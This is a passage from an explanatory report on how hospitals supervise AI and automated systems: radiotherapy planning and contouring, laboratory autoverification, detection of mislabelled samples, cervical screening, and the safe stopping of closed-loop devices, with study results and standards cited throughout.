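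Choosing between two plans is also easier than approving one, because each plan shows the reviewer what the other could have achieved. A department that uses AI to save time will rarely pay for a second plan. Princess Margaret itself went on to use AI plans for most of its prostate patients. Writing the software had taken about six months, but validating it and winning over the staff took more than two years. (McIntosh and Purdie receive royalties from RaySearch Laboratories, which makes planning software.)

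Newer systems are faster and work for other cancers. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* (2025) reports that plans produced with one click fell within the normal variation between human investigators. The Asharq Al-Awsat newspaper article *الذكاء الاصطناعي وتخطيط علاج السرطان... من ساعات إلى دقائق* describes a September 2026 study of 33 lung cancer patients. The system took about eight minutes per plan, compared with two to three hours for specialists. Three doctors who did not know where each plan came from found 87.9% of the automatic plans acceptable without changes.

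In both the Toronto and the lung study, doctors considered roughly one AI plan in nine unfit to use without changes. If they were right, planning software still fails often enough for a reasonably careful reviewer to reduce errors, since the break-even error rate for such a reviewer is only a few per cent. But this failure rate is based on the doctors' own judgments, so it can't be used to work out how many bad plans they accepted or how many good ones they rejected.

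### What oncologists change in AI outlines

Outlines are easier to score than plans, because researchers can compare them with a reference outline. The usual measure is the Dice score, which for two outlines *A* and *B* is

2 × (volume shared by *A* and *B*) / (volume of *A* + volume of *B*).

It is 1 if the outlines are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (2025) used it to compare three kinds of outline for 25 patients: the AI's draft, the same draft after an oncologist had edited it, and one that the oncologist drew by hand. These are the average scores against the reference for the first of two oncologists:

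| Structure | AI alone | AI draft, edited | Drawn by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Rectum | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Bladder | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

For the target and the rectum, editing closed more than half of the gap in accuracy between the AI's outlines and the hand-drawn ones, but the oncologist still did better without the AI. The difference was clearer at the boundary of the target, where, with the worst 5% of points excluded, the distance between outline and reference reached 9.7 mm for the AI alone, 8.3 mm after editing and 5.8 mm by hand. Starting from a weaker AI's outlines seems to have worsened a good oncologist's work, whereas in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians worsened the results of a good AI.

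The study's title suggests automation bias, and the oncologist may well have trusted the draft too much, but other explanations are possible. People who edit a draft may stop once it looks acceptable, and hand-drawn outlines would score higher against a hand-drawn reference if the people who drew them shared habits. The scores also varied between patients by more than the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

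Oncologists change much less when they start from a better draft. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (2025), four oncologists edited AI outlines of the prostate target and the rectum. The median Dice score between draft and edited version was between 0.97 and 0.99 for each oncologist, so they typically changed the outline very little. They made larger changes in a few cases, where the lowest scores were 0.88 to 0.92. The oncologists differed more from one another in their largest corrections than in their typical ones.

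An important edit can still produce a score near 1. For a round target of 60 ml, the score is 0.98 even if the draft leaves out a slice almost 6 mm thick at one end. If that slice contains tumour, the oncologist who restores it has prevented a serious error. An inattentive oncologist who tidied one edge and signed would produce the same score.

Grading edits by their purpose is more informative. *CT-based deep learning auto-segmentation of high-risk clinical target volume* (2026), a study of cervical cancer treatment with a radiation source placed inside the body, uses three grades. An outline needs no correction if it is acceptable as drawn, minor correction if part of its edge must be adjusted, and major correction if it needs extensive editing, a near-complete redraw, or the repair of a clinically important miss. Two senior oncologists agreed on one grade for each outline, which makes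 the grades easy to count but hides how often the two would have disagreed.

The reference outline is uncertain. *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool* (2025) reports that the AI in the Ethos treatment system mostly matched the reference outlines about as closely as human experts match each other in other studies. Many edits may therefore replace one acceptable outline with another. The researchers had only one reference outline per patient, so they could not tell such edits from necessary ones.

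Staff also tend to agree more when they all start from an AI draft. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (2026) interprets this as a sign that they follow the draft. More agreement is good for patients if the draft is right, since treatment then depends less on who is on duty. But staff can also agree because they all accepted the same misplaced border. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (2026), a systematic review, includes a 2019 experiment in which eight oncologists edited AI outlines of 20 throat tumours. The experiment's analysis of agreement used no consensus outline, so it could measure how consistent the edited outlines were but not whether they were correct.

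The bladder study selected treatment sessions in which two algorithms' outlines of the target differed by more than 5 mm along part of its edge. At least one outline must be inaccurate there, so these cases can show whether physicians follow a poor outline as readily as a good one, which earlier studies had not examined.

### Whether the edits change the dose

Correcting an AI's organ outlines protects a patient only if it changes where the radiation goes. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (2025), junior doctors needed about ten minutes to correct the AI's outlines of the pelvic organs. The paper compared treatment plans based on the corrected and uncorrected outlines and found no difference in the dose to the target or the organs.

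Dose falls steeply at the edge of the target and more gently further away, so moving the far wall of the bladder by 3 mm hardly affects the plan, but the same edit to the wall beside the prostate could matter. An average over many patients might also hide a large change in dose for one of them.

The result is about organs and should not be extended to the target, whose outline the software uses to direct the dose. According to the bladder study, a small underdosed area can determine how well the whole treatment works, and the target's edge does not strictly follow anything visible on the scan because the target includes tissue with possible microscopic spread. An oncologist may know from a biopsy or an operation note where the edge should be.

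AI also occasionally makes gross errors. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* warns of outlines in the wrong part of the body, and of failures on anatomy missing from the training data, such as anatomy changed by surgery or by a spacer beside the rectum. A department could therefore ask reviewers to look over every outline for gross errors, and to edit in detail only the target and the organs close to it.

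In the prostate study, three doctors considered 75% of the automatic plans superior to the manual ones. Five manual plans, which were the patients' actual treatment plans, needed revision because the high-dose region did not fit the target closely enough. Humans had approved these plans, and the problem was discovered by comparing them with automatic plans. Some automatic plans exceeded the maximum dose for an organ, but the reviewers accepted them because the dose was generally lower elsewhere. That may have been sensible, but it shows that plan review relies heavily on judgement.

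### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The outline studies relied on errors the AI happened to make. To measure how many errors plan reviewers detect, researchers have to plant known ones. They could take copies of old plans and shift the target by 8 mm in one, shorten the outline of the rectum in another, and enter the wrong number of sessions in a third. Reviewers would then check these plans, mixed with many sound ones, without knowing how many were faulty.

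Including sound plans lets researchers estimate how often reviewers wrongly override them. The planted errors should vary in size, since an obvious one, such as a target in the wrong half of the pelvis, tests little beyond whether the reviewer looked at the plan. They should also be about as rare as errors in ordinary work.

Testing whether reviewers catch planted errors takes many reviews if faulty plans are kept rare. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. With one faulty plan in 20, even this imprecise result would take 400 reviews. Several hospitals could share a set of test plans, or one department could add a few each month and accumulate results over some years. The test plans must stay in a system that cannot send them to a treatment machine.

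### When the patient is already on the table

In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff remake the plan while the patient lies on the treatment table. A new scan shows that day's anatomy, AI redraws the outlines, software calculates a new plan, and a member of staff approves it before the beam starts. This can help greatly with the bladder and bowel, which change shape from day to day. It also leaves staff minutes instead of hours to review the plan.

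Editing time matters because the patient's anatomy keeps moving. In an invented example, a bladder that holds 150 ml at the scan and fills at 3 ml a minute will hold 180 ml after ten minutes. If it were a sphere, its wall would have moved outwards by about 2 mm. A real bladder expands mostly where it has room, so parts of the wall may move further. An oncologist who spends ten minutes correcting a 1 mm error may therefore approve an outline that fits the patient less well than the unedited draft did at the start, although correcting a 10 mm error would still be well worth the time.

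So an edit that is useful at a desk can be harmful while the patient is on the treatment table, because the harm from delay is no longer small. The ten minutes that junior doctors spent on pelvic organs, with no effect on dose, would be a poor use of the patient's time there. The paper identifies limited time as a primary challenge for online adaptive treatment and describes removing this editing step as beneficial.

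Staff can still use the little time they have to look for gross errors in the plan and check the target. They can take another image just before the beam starts to see whether anything has moved, and agree in advance when to abandon the new plan and use the original one. Wider safety margins around the target would also allow for some movement, but would irradiate more healthy tissue.

### Which errors the other checks can catch

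Hospitals supplement human review with other checks, each of which catches different errors. In an independent dose calculation, a second program recalculates the dose from the planned beams. To measure the dose before treatment, staff deliver the plan to a block of material with detectors in it. During delivery, a panel behind the patient can record the radiation that passes through, or software can read the machine's logs.

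| Error | Human review | Independent calculation | Measurement before treatment | Check during delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline in the wrong place | Yes, if the reviewer studies the scan | No | No | No |
| Wrong dose prescribed | Yes, if the reviewer knows the case | No | No | No |
| Planning software miscalculates the dose | Only if the error is gross | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| Machine cannot deliver the plan accurately | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes, once the beam is on |
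| Patient has moved, or anatomy has changed | No | No | No | Often with a panel, not with logs |

The first row is the most important for AI. None of the three technical checks tests whether the approved outline is correct, so the machine can deliver the planned dose to the wrong place and still pass all three. If a hospital dropped human review of outlines and kept the other checks, it would have no protection against the errors that outlining software introduces.

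A second AI could provide some of this supervision. Software can compare two systems' outlines and refer the patient to an oncologist if they differ by more than a few millimetres. This would work well when one system puts an outline in the wrong part of the body, but it would fail for a patient with a rectal spacer if both systems had learned from similar scans that didn't include one. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* suggests mandatory physician review where anatomy is high-risk or the software's confidence is low, which is a form of selective referral.

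People are poor at catching the errors in the lower rows of the table. A reviewer cannot see by eye that the software has overestimated the dose behind a metal hip by 4%, and an oncologist who approves a plan cannot know how the patient will lie during treatment two days later. More careful human review would not help much with either problem.

Checks during delivery happen after radiation has begun, but many patients receive their dose in small portions. If staff find a fault after the first of 20 equal sessions, they can still correct the remaining 95% of the planned dose. When the whole dose is given in a single session, they may find the fault too late. In online adaptive treatment, staff can't measure the new plan on a block of material because the patient is already on the table, so they have to rely more on independent calculation and on checks during delivery.

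### What professional bodies recommend

*Clinical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Medical Imaging and Radiotherapy* (International Atomic Energy Agency, 2026) gives the most detailed current advice. It is for medical physicists, and its endorsers include the American Association of Physicists in Medicine and the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology. The agency presents it as expert opinion, not a consensus of its member states.

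The guidance combines checks at all three stages. Before use, physicists should test a system with local patients, scanners and staff, including difficult cases, and repeat the tests after major changes such as a new scanner. They should also analyse what could go wrong, from faulty input to staff losing their skills. NCCP likewise calls for rigorous validation on local data.

For individual patients, the IAEA describes checks such as flagging a suspicious outline, correcting it, or recalculating an unexpected dose with a Monte Carlo method, which simulates the paths of many particles. These checks can be manual or automatic, and the risk analysis should determine where they are needed. This approach is more flexible than asking a person to inspect everything with equal care. Staff should record each pass or failure so the department can find groups of patients for whom the AI does badly.

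The guidance also recommends that departments monitor the staff who check the AI's outlines. Physicists can track how much staff corrected the outlines over the past month, and a decline may be a sign of complacency. To tell complacency from an improvement in the software, a department could have experts redraw a random sample of the outlines that staff left unchanged.

Automatic checks need similar attention because they can stop working without anyone noticing. The IAEA recommends routinely testing them with data that should trigger an alarm, and ideally blocking clinical use of the AI while its checks are inactive. It also recommends training staff for periods when the AI is unavailable, so that they don't lose their skills. Staff may rehearse the loss of a critical system, as in a fire drill.

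## Supervision of AI in laboratory diagnosis

Staff can look carefully at every radiotherapy plan, but a hospital laboratory produces too many results for that. The biochemistry laboratory of a 535-bed university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, runs about 270,000 tests a month, according to Çinpolat's *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (2026). Since 2023, software there has released about 71% of the results without anyone reading them first. Many people would not call this software AI, because it follows fixed rules that the laboratory wrote. But the laboratory still had to decide which outputs a person should check, and researchers are starting to replace such rules with machine learning.

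### From the vein to the ward

A doctor orders a test, and someone draws the blood and labels the tube. Every later step relies on that label. *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* cites a European study in which, in up to 16% of cases, staff drawing blood failed to identify the patient as guidelines require.

The laboratory logs the tube, spins it to separate the cells from the serum, and loads it onto an analyser. The analyser measures the potassium and estimates how many red cells have burst. It can dilute the sample and repeat the test by itself if a result is beyond its measuring range. The results then go to middleware, a program that connects the analysers to the laboratory's records.

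In a laboratory without autoverification, a technician and then a clinical biochemist evaluate the results before the ward sees them, as *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* describes. With autoverification, the middleware selects the results they need to look at. AI is also appearing earlier in the process. The critical review *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* covers tools that suggest tests, sort tubes and assess sample quality.

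### One potassium result, rule by rule

Suppose a patient's potassium is 5.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L), up from 4.2 five weeks ago. The table applies the Çanakkale rules to this result, with an invented normal range of 3.5 to 5.1 and an invented critical limit of 6.0.

| Rule | What the software finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quality control | The analyser measured its control samples correctly | Pass |
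| Analyser flags | No clot, carry-over from another sample or mechanical fault | Pass |
| Sample quality | Few burst red cells | Pass |
| Plausible range | 5.0 is within the normal range and the analyser's measuring range | Pass |
| Consistency with other tests | No pattern that suggests contamination or a delayed sample | Pass |
| Comparison with the last result | A rise of 19%, when the limit is 14.4% | Fail |
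| Critical value | 5.0 is below the critical limit | Pass |

The software holds any result that fails even one rule, so it holds this one and shows a specialist which rule the result failed. The specialist may find that the patient has started a drug that raises potassium, or may suspect that the blood came from someone else and ask for a new sample. If the earlier result had been 4.5, the rise would have been only 11%, and the software would have released the new result.

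The 14.4% limit comes from a formula for how much two results from a stable patient normally differ:

limit = 1.96 × √2 × √(*a*² + *b*²).

Here *a* is the variation in the measurement and *b* is the natural variation within a person, both in per cent. For potassium, the combined variation √(*a*² + *b*²) is about 5.2%. The factor 1.96 means that about one comparison in 20 will exceed the limit even if nothing has changed. If tubes have ten such tests each and the variations are independent, about 40% of tubes from stable patients will have at least one false alarm. This may partly explain why the software released 71% of results but only 21% of tubes.

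For most chemistry tests, the laboratory widens the normal range to allow for measurement error, but it releases a potassium result automatically only if it falls within the normal range itself. A person therefore sees every high or low potassium result, so the main danger is a result that looks normal but is wrong.

Contamination can produce such a result. Some blood-count tubes contain potassium EDTA, an additive that prevents clotting by binding calcium. Even a little of it in the potassium sample raises the measured potassium and lowers the calcium. The Çanakkale software checks for this pattern only when potassium is above 7. If contamination raised a patient's potassium from a dangerously low 2.9 to 4.1, the software would release the result without this check, provided the patient had no recent potassium for comparison and the result passed every other rule. A technologist reading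 hundreds of results an hour might well miss the error too.

### Fixed rules and machine-learned verification

People choose every threshold in fixed rules, while in machine-learned verification a program learns from past results which combinations of values need review. Farrell (2024) notes in *Multivariate anomaly detection models enhance identification of errors* that conventional rules judge each substance separately and can miss unusual patterns, such as those caused by tube additives. A learned model might flag a potassium of 4.1 as unusual given that patient's calcium and magnesium. However, staff can test a fixed rule with values just above and below its threshold, whereas a learned model may have no single threshold for potassium.

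Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol (2026), in *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, compared the two methods on 63,201 blood counts from a Thai hospital. They trained models on 80% of the counts and tested them on the other 12,641, of which about 3,900 needed review. The published percentages give these approximate numbers for the hospital's rules and for the best model at two settings:

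| Method | Released, but needed review | Held needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's fixed rules | 430 | 4,760 |
| Learned model, cautious setting | 100 | 2,710 |
| Learned model, less cautious setting | 190 | 1,620 |

The model did better on both kinds of error at either setting. However, the usual reason a result "needed review" was that the analyser's count of the different white cells disagreed with a person's count under the microscope, by as little as 5% for the most common type. Such a disagreement may not affect treatment, and the person's count can be wrong too. The researchers also left out comparisons with earlier results, an important part of ordinary autoverification. They tested the model on counts from the same hospital and year as the training data, so the study doesn't show how well it performs under drift.

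### Automatic release compared with manual review

Automatic release saved a little time in Çanakkale. Çinpolat compared a month before autoverification with an equivalent month after it. The median time from receiving a sample to verifying the result fell by 6 minutes for emergency tests and 12 minutes for routine ones. The share of results that missed the laboratory's time targets (75 minutes for emergency tests and 240 for routine ones) fell from 6.4% to 5.8%. The gain may be small because somebody still has to review at least one result from most tubes.

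Errors are harder to count. *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* describes a trial run in which the software passed 4,540 of 5,913 samples. Two senior technologists reviewed 151 of the passed samples and found no errors that the software had missed, though the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 2%. In full use, the system passed 75% of 57,488 samples. The researchers then examined 381 of the samples it had held and found that it had held 36 of them only because a thyroid value was outside the preset range. Some of these holds may have been needless, but an abnormal value can deserve a second look even if it is correct.

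The technologists' judgement was the reference standard, so the study could not detect errors that both they and the software missed. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* relies on weaker evidence. It acknowledges that the error rate is hard to assess, and infers that the system is at least as safe as manual verification because patients and clinicians reported no obvious errors for nearly two years.

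A lack of error reports is not very reassuring, because laboratories overlook many errors. *How many mislabelled samples go unidentified?* compared the blood types of samples labelled as the same patient's and found discrepancies in 3.17 per 1,000, while the laboratory had identified only 1.15 mislabelled samples per 1,000 in the same period. Even this method misses mix-ups between people with the same blood type.

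Undetected errors can also affect treatment. Fluid from a drip can dilute a blood sample and make the patient look anaemic. *Identification of IV fluid contamination in complete blood counts* estimates that this happened in about 2% of the sets of three inpatient blood counts it examined. At two institutions in 2024, 2,376 potentially unnecessary transfusions followed contaminated counts. That number is uncertain because the study used machine learning to identify contamination and later haemoglobin levels to judge whether the transfusions were needed. The study shows that existing checks miss consequential errors, but not whether more human review or better software would catch them.

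### Mislabelled samples, and the staff who supervised an AI

A mislabelled sample is difficult to catch because the analyser can measure it accurately and still report the result for the wrong patient. Staff usually look for an implausible change since the last result. *Identifying mislabelled samples* (Farrell, 2021) tested how well they do this by simulating swaps between patients' kidney and salt results, including potassium. The best of eight machine-learning models classified 92.1% of 14,140 sets of test results correctly. Laboratory staff classified 77.8% of a random 500 sets correctly, less than the 86.5% achieved by a simple decision tree.

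*Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021) tested whether a supervisor could improve on a model by correcting its occasional mistakes. Laboratory staff saw the model's predictions and the underlying results for 510 sets, half of them mislabelled, and made the final decision. The researchers had created the mislabelling swaps themselves, so they knew the right answer in every case.

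| | Mislabelled sets missed | Correct sets flagged | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 24 | 14 | 38 | 92.5% |
| AI with staff supervision | 67 | 29 | 96 | 81.2% |

Supervision added 58 errors overall, so staff must have changed at least 58 (about 12%) of the AI's 472 correct answers to wrong ones. (These counts are calculated from the published percentages.) If they also corrected some of its mistakes, they must have changed more than 58. This is the clearest laboratory evidence for the manufacturers' argument that human intervention can make a system perform worse.

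The experiment has limits, though. Staff could judge only the numbers and apparently could not phone the ward, check the blood type or ask for a new sample, which are much better ways to tell whether a sample is mislabelled. Half of the sets were also mislabelled, whereas *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* puts the real rate at about 1 in 1,000, which is probably an underestimate.

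At that rate, 100,000 samples would include about 100 mislabelled ones. If the model performed as it did in the experiment, it would catch about 91 of them but also flag almost 5,500 correct samples. With staff supervising as before, the laboratory would catch about 74 and flag about 11,400. Supervision would still make things worse, but a laboratory could not let the AI reject samples by itself either, since about 98% of its alarms would be false. It would make more sense for an alarm to prompt a quick check that provides new information, such as a blood type.

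Later work has dealt with some of these problems. The host of a 2023 podcast from the journal *Clinical Chemistry* said that early models could not handle missing values and raised many false alarms, but that a newer model from Farrell had better results. For blood counts too, models were more accurate, sensitive and specific than manual review, according to *Machine learning models outperform manual result review*. In a 2025 *Clinical Chemistry* podcast, Brendan Graham reported that the method developed for adults also worked for younger patients at another institution. These studies support using machine learning to detect mislabelled samples, but they do not repeat the test of staff supervising it.

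Supervisors who reject too many correct predictions might do better if they trusted the AI more, but explanations do not seem to increase trust. In *Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2022), half of the volunteers saw explanations alongside the AI's predictions for the same kind of task, and their trust did not improve.

### Cervical smears, tissue slides, blood films and culture plates

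Reading an image is a different task from comparing numbers. A trained person may recognise an abnormal cell at once but struggle to compare seven substances across two dates. Findings about mislabelled samples are therefore weak evidence about microscope work.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) was a randomised trial of automation in cervical screening in Greater Manchester, with samples from 72,837 women. For 48,271 of them, staff read the slide both by hand and with an automated microscope, which picked out fields that might contain abnormal cells and showed them to a screener. Doctors acted on the worse of the two results, so the women kept the protection of the manual reading.

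Automation-assisted reading detected 8% fewer cases of cervical changes serious enough to treat (plausible range 5% to 15%). Doctors identified these cases after referring women for a closer examination. Women with two normal readings usually had no such examination, so the trial compares the two methods but can't show how much disease both methods missed.

In most of the missed cases, the screener had not recognised abnormal cells that the machine had shown them. Screeners could read an estimated 60 to 80% more slides a day with the machine, but generally found the work more monotonous. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* had credited such interactive systems with reducing fatigue and increasing job satisfaction. Speed and monotony may have made the screeners less attentive, although the trial did not test this.

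One of the two automated systems in the trial could also mark slides as needing no human review. The 22% of slides it marked contained only 3.1% of the serious cases. Kitchener and colleagues considered this function very reliable, although they recommended against automation-assisted reading in general. The system was better at choosing slides that nobody needed to read than at helping a person read the rest, which favours referring only some slides to a person over having a person supervise every slide.

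Other studies found that automation detected more abnormalities. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a cohort study of 0.7 million women, AI-assisted reading found more cases of serious disease than manual reading, and cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the AI's normal results. In *Comparison of the Diagnostic Utility of Manual Screening and the ThinPrep Imaging System*, by Özcan, Kımıloğlu and colleagues (2020), a researcher re-read 1,500 archived slides by both methods, and the automated method found 20% more high-grade abnormalities.

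Neither study is stronger evidence than MAVARIC on whether automation finds more disease. In a cohort study, the groups may differ in ways that affect detection, and a researcher re-reading archived slides isn't under the same pressure as a screener. But the 2020 cohort used a newer AI than the Manchester laboratories had between 2006 and 2009, so MAVARIC can't establish how well current systems work.

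Recent evidence on tissue slides is more favourable to AI. In the 2026 lung pathology trial, AI improved pathologists' diagnoses more often than it worsened them. That AI displayed a prediction for each sample, while the Manchester microscope directed the screener to parts of the slide. In addition, surgeons usually take lung tissue because they suspect disease, whereas nearly all screening slides are normal, so a screener's attention can fade more easily. The benefit does not extend to every slide-reading task. In another 2026 study, pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells did slightly worse after seeing AI advice.

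*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) proposes letting AI decide some cases alone and support people on the rest. Its authors include a histopathologist and an employee of Histofy, a pathology software company. The proposal resembles the function that worked well in MAVARIC, but the paper is an argument, not a report of a trial.

For blood films, software more often decides whether a person needs to look at all. Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol's model holds back a blood count if the sample may contain leukaemia cells or clumped platelets, which can make the platelet count falsely low. They cite a study by Fang and colleagues in which a neural network detected clumps with a sensitivity and specificity above 90%, better than the analyser's own warning. A person still has to examine the film if the software raises an alarm, but nobody will notice clumps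 that the software misses.

Automation of bacterial cultures has mainly saved time. In *Benefit analysis of the auto-verification system of intelligent inspection for microorganisms*, a mass spectrometer produced identifications of bacteria from patients' cultures at about 12:30, and technologists at first verified the reports one by one after lunch. When staff could upload the identifications straight away, the average time to a preliminary report fell from 35.2 to 31.9 hours. The study tested how a laboratory releases identifications, so it doesn't show how well software reads photographs of culture plates.

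### Whether constant checking makes laboratory care worse

Constant human checks could harm patients in several ways, and researchers have followed none of them all the way to patients' health.

| Route to harm | What researchers have measured | What people infer |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Results reached wards somewhat sooner with automatic release | Faster results improved patients' health |
| Fatigue | Cervical screeners found automated reading monotonous | Tired technologists release more wrong results |
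| Inconsistent release | Experts differed in how well they spotted simulated errors | Patients' care depends on who is on duty |
| Wrongful overrides | Staff made an AI less accurate on 510 simulated sets | Staff often reject correct results in routine work, and this harms patients |

The evidence on delay comes from working laboratories, but a median saving of 6 minutes on emergency tests would matter to only a few patients. A three-hour saving on a culture could matter more if a doctor is waiting for the result to choose an antibiotic. Papers on autoverification often mention fatigue without measuring it. *Combined strategy of knowledge‐based rule selection and historical data percentile‐based range determination*, for example, says that technologists inevitably tire and may make mistakes, and gives this as a reason to automate.

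Software applies the same rule at 3 a.m. as at noon, so it is more consistent than a group of people. There is little direct evidence that staff differ. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control* describes an experiment in which a statistical model was better than 7 of 11 laboratory experts at detecting planted errors and was not inferior to the other four. But if the rule is badly chosen, the software lets through the same error every time.

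The claim is therefore too broad. It is probably right for detecting mislabelled samples from numbers alone, where supervision clearly lowered accuracy. It is also plausible for the thousands of ordinary results that nobody has time to read properly. MAVARIC is evidence against it for cervical slides, because full manual reading found more disease than the faster, machine-guided method. A specialist who reviews a held potassium result can look up the patient's drugs or ask for another sample, so none of this evidence supports removing them.

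### What laboratory standards require

The main international standard for medical laboratories, ISO 15189:2022, generally expects authorised staff to review results before release, but it permits automatic release under certain conditions. PJLA's *ISO/IEC 15189:2022 Working Document* (2023), an accreditation body's checklist, turns the requirements into questions for an audit:

- Validation: the laboratory must specify, validate and approve the release rules before use, and the staff responsible for releasing results must understand them.
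- Re-checking: it must review the rules regularly, and verify them after any system change that could affect how they work and put patients at risk.
- Records: it must be able to identify the results that the software held for manual review and, as appropriate, trace who reviewed them and when.
- Suspension: it must have a procedure for suspending automatic release rapidly when necessary.

The checklist sets no interval for the regular review and no maximum rate of missed errors, so a laboratory has to choose both. Leaving these choices to the laboratory may be adequate for fixed rules, which change only when someone edits them. A learned model can drift without any edit, so Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol call for continued monitoring and for retraining when performance falls.

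The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, also requires them to verify that an autoverification system works before they use it, according to *Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification*. This can take a lot of work. The laboratory in that paper has 25,487 rules and automatically issues about 80,000 reports a day, so it built software to help validate the rules. In Çanakkale, validation took about six months. Staff tested the system with simulated results at every threshold and with difficult real samples, such as those with burst red cells.

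Marquardt, Stang and colleagues (2019) give more detailed advice in *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines*, a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute. They say a laboratory must have a rule that stops automatic release of results whenever the analyser signals a malfunction. They also warn that rule sets bought from a vendor can be ineffective and even dangerous if they don't suit the laboratory's equipment and patients. The institute reaffirmed the guideline without changes in June 2025. The guideline excludes microbiology and tissue pathology, so it doesn't cover AI that reads culture plates or tissue slides.

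If a laboratory discovers a fault that could harm patients, ISO 15189 requires it to halt testing and withhold reports. It must also assess the results it may already have released, correct them where necessary, and specify who can authorise the work to resume. The College of American Pathologists also requires an up-to-date record of the rules, detailed enough to use if the system fails (Goodman and Sarewitz, 2021, *2021 CAP Accreditation Checklists Update*). Staff would still need time to apply the rules by hand. If the Çanakkale laboratory suspended automatic release, its specialists would have about 6,400 more results to read each day, which would take almost 11 hours even at six seconds per result.

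## What happens when a running system is stopped

When a laboratory suspends autoverification, unread results pile up, which can harm a patient who is waiting for one. That software only provides information, whereas an insulin pump or a ventilator acts directly on the body, and the patient may depend on it from hour to hour or breath to breath. Stopping such a device ends the software's decisions, but keeping the patient safe also requires a workable backup, someone who can run it, and enough time for that person to take over.

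### What a halt leaves behind

| System | After the software halts | What a safe state requires |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tool for scans | The scan is still there, without the tool's reading | Staff know the tool is off, and someone reads the scan |
| Laboratory analyser | Tubes and half-finished tests are still inside | A record of which tests finished, and another analyser for urgent samples |
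| Radiation beam | The patient has received part of the dose | An exact record of the dose so far |
| Automated insulin delivery | The patient gets no insulin, or a fixed rate | A suitable preset rate, and a user who knows it is running |
| Ventilator that adjusts oxygen | Oxygen stays at one setting | Breathing support continues, and staff can change the setting |

Doctors can read a scan without a diagnostic tool, so they usually lose only its help when it is stopped. Stopping it can do more harm if nobody notices. If the tool normally moves suspected bleeds to the top of the reading list, radiologists who don't know it is off may assume an unmarked scan is less urgent than it is.

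When an analyser stops, blood samples may wait too long before staff separate the cells. The cells then leak potassium, which can make the potassium result falsely high. Staff also need to know which tube is which, or some patients will have to give blood again.

Staff can easily turn off a radiation beam, but they can't undo the dose already given. If the machine loses its record of that dose halfway through a session, staff can't tell how much to deliver next. They might underdose the tumour or irradiate the same tissue twice.

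On a ventilator with automatic oxygen control, a person might want to stop either the algorithm or the ventilation itself. A single button that stopped both could kill a patient who can't breathe unaided. Stopping only the algorithm is much safer, but the device still needs an oxygen setting. Suppose the sensor slips and reads falsely low, and the algorithm raises the oxygen in response. Holding the last setting would preserve that error, while returning to the setting from an hour ago would be wrong if the patient really had got worse. The manufacturer has to choose a default in advance, and no default is right for every patient. (The eye-surgery robot poses the same problem in a fraction of a second.)

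### When a stop does more good than harm

Let *p* be the chance that the system is really failing, *F* the harm if it continues while failing, and *S* the harm of stopping it. (*S* stood for the harm of a wrongful override in the earlier condition.) If a stop prevents *F*, and costs *S* whether or not the fault is real, staff should stop the system when

*p* × *F* > *S*.

With *F* = 5 and *S* = 1, the threshold is 20%. A nurse who thinks there is a 25% chance of a fault should stop the device. If the nurse thinks the chance is 10%, they should leave it running and investigate.

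An alarm raises *p*, but often by less than people expect. Suppose 1 session in 1,000 fails, and an alarm catches 90% of failures but also sounds in 1% of normal sessions. In 100,000 sessions, the alarm sounds in 90 of the 100 failed sessions and 999 of the 99,900 normal ones. The probability of a real failure after an alarm is therefore only about 8%, well below the threshold.

The next table compares three policies over the same 100,000 sessions. The second check is an independent test that confirms 95% of real failures and 5% of false alarms.

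| Policy | Total harm if a stop costs 1 | Total harm if a stop costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | 500 | 500 |
| Stop at every alarm | 1,139 | 50 |
| Stop only if a second check agrees | 208 | 73 |

If a stop does 1 unit of harm, stopping at every alarm does more than twice as much harm as ignoring the alarms. If a stop does no harm, stopping at every alarm is better than ignoring them, and also better than using the second check, which misses a few real failures. The second check helps most when stopping does a lot of harm and the check is quick. If the check takes ten minutes, a failing device may do much of its harm in the meantime.

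The quality of the safe state therefore affects the decision to stop. If engineers improved the backup mode so that a stop caused a harm of 0.2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to 4%, and every alarm in this example would justify a stop. COCIR's worry about badly timed interventions applies most strongly to devices that their manufacturers have not made safe to stop.

### Fallback modes, alarms and handover

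A closed-loop device measures something in the body, compares it with a target and adjusts treatment automatically. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers automated insulin delivery, ventilators that adjust oxygen, and pumps that adjust blood-pressure drugs. It refers manufacturers to an international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, for much of the detail.

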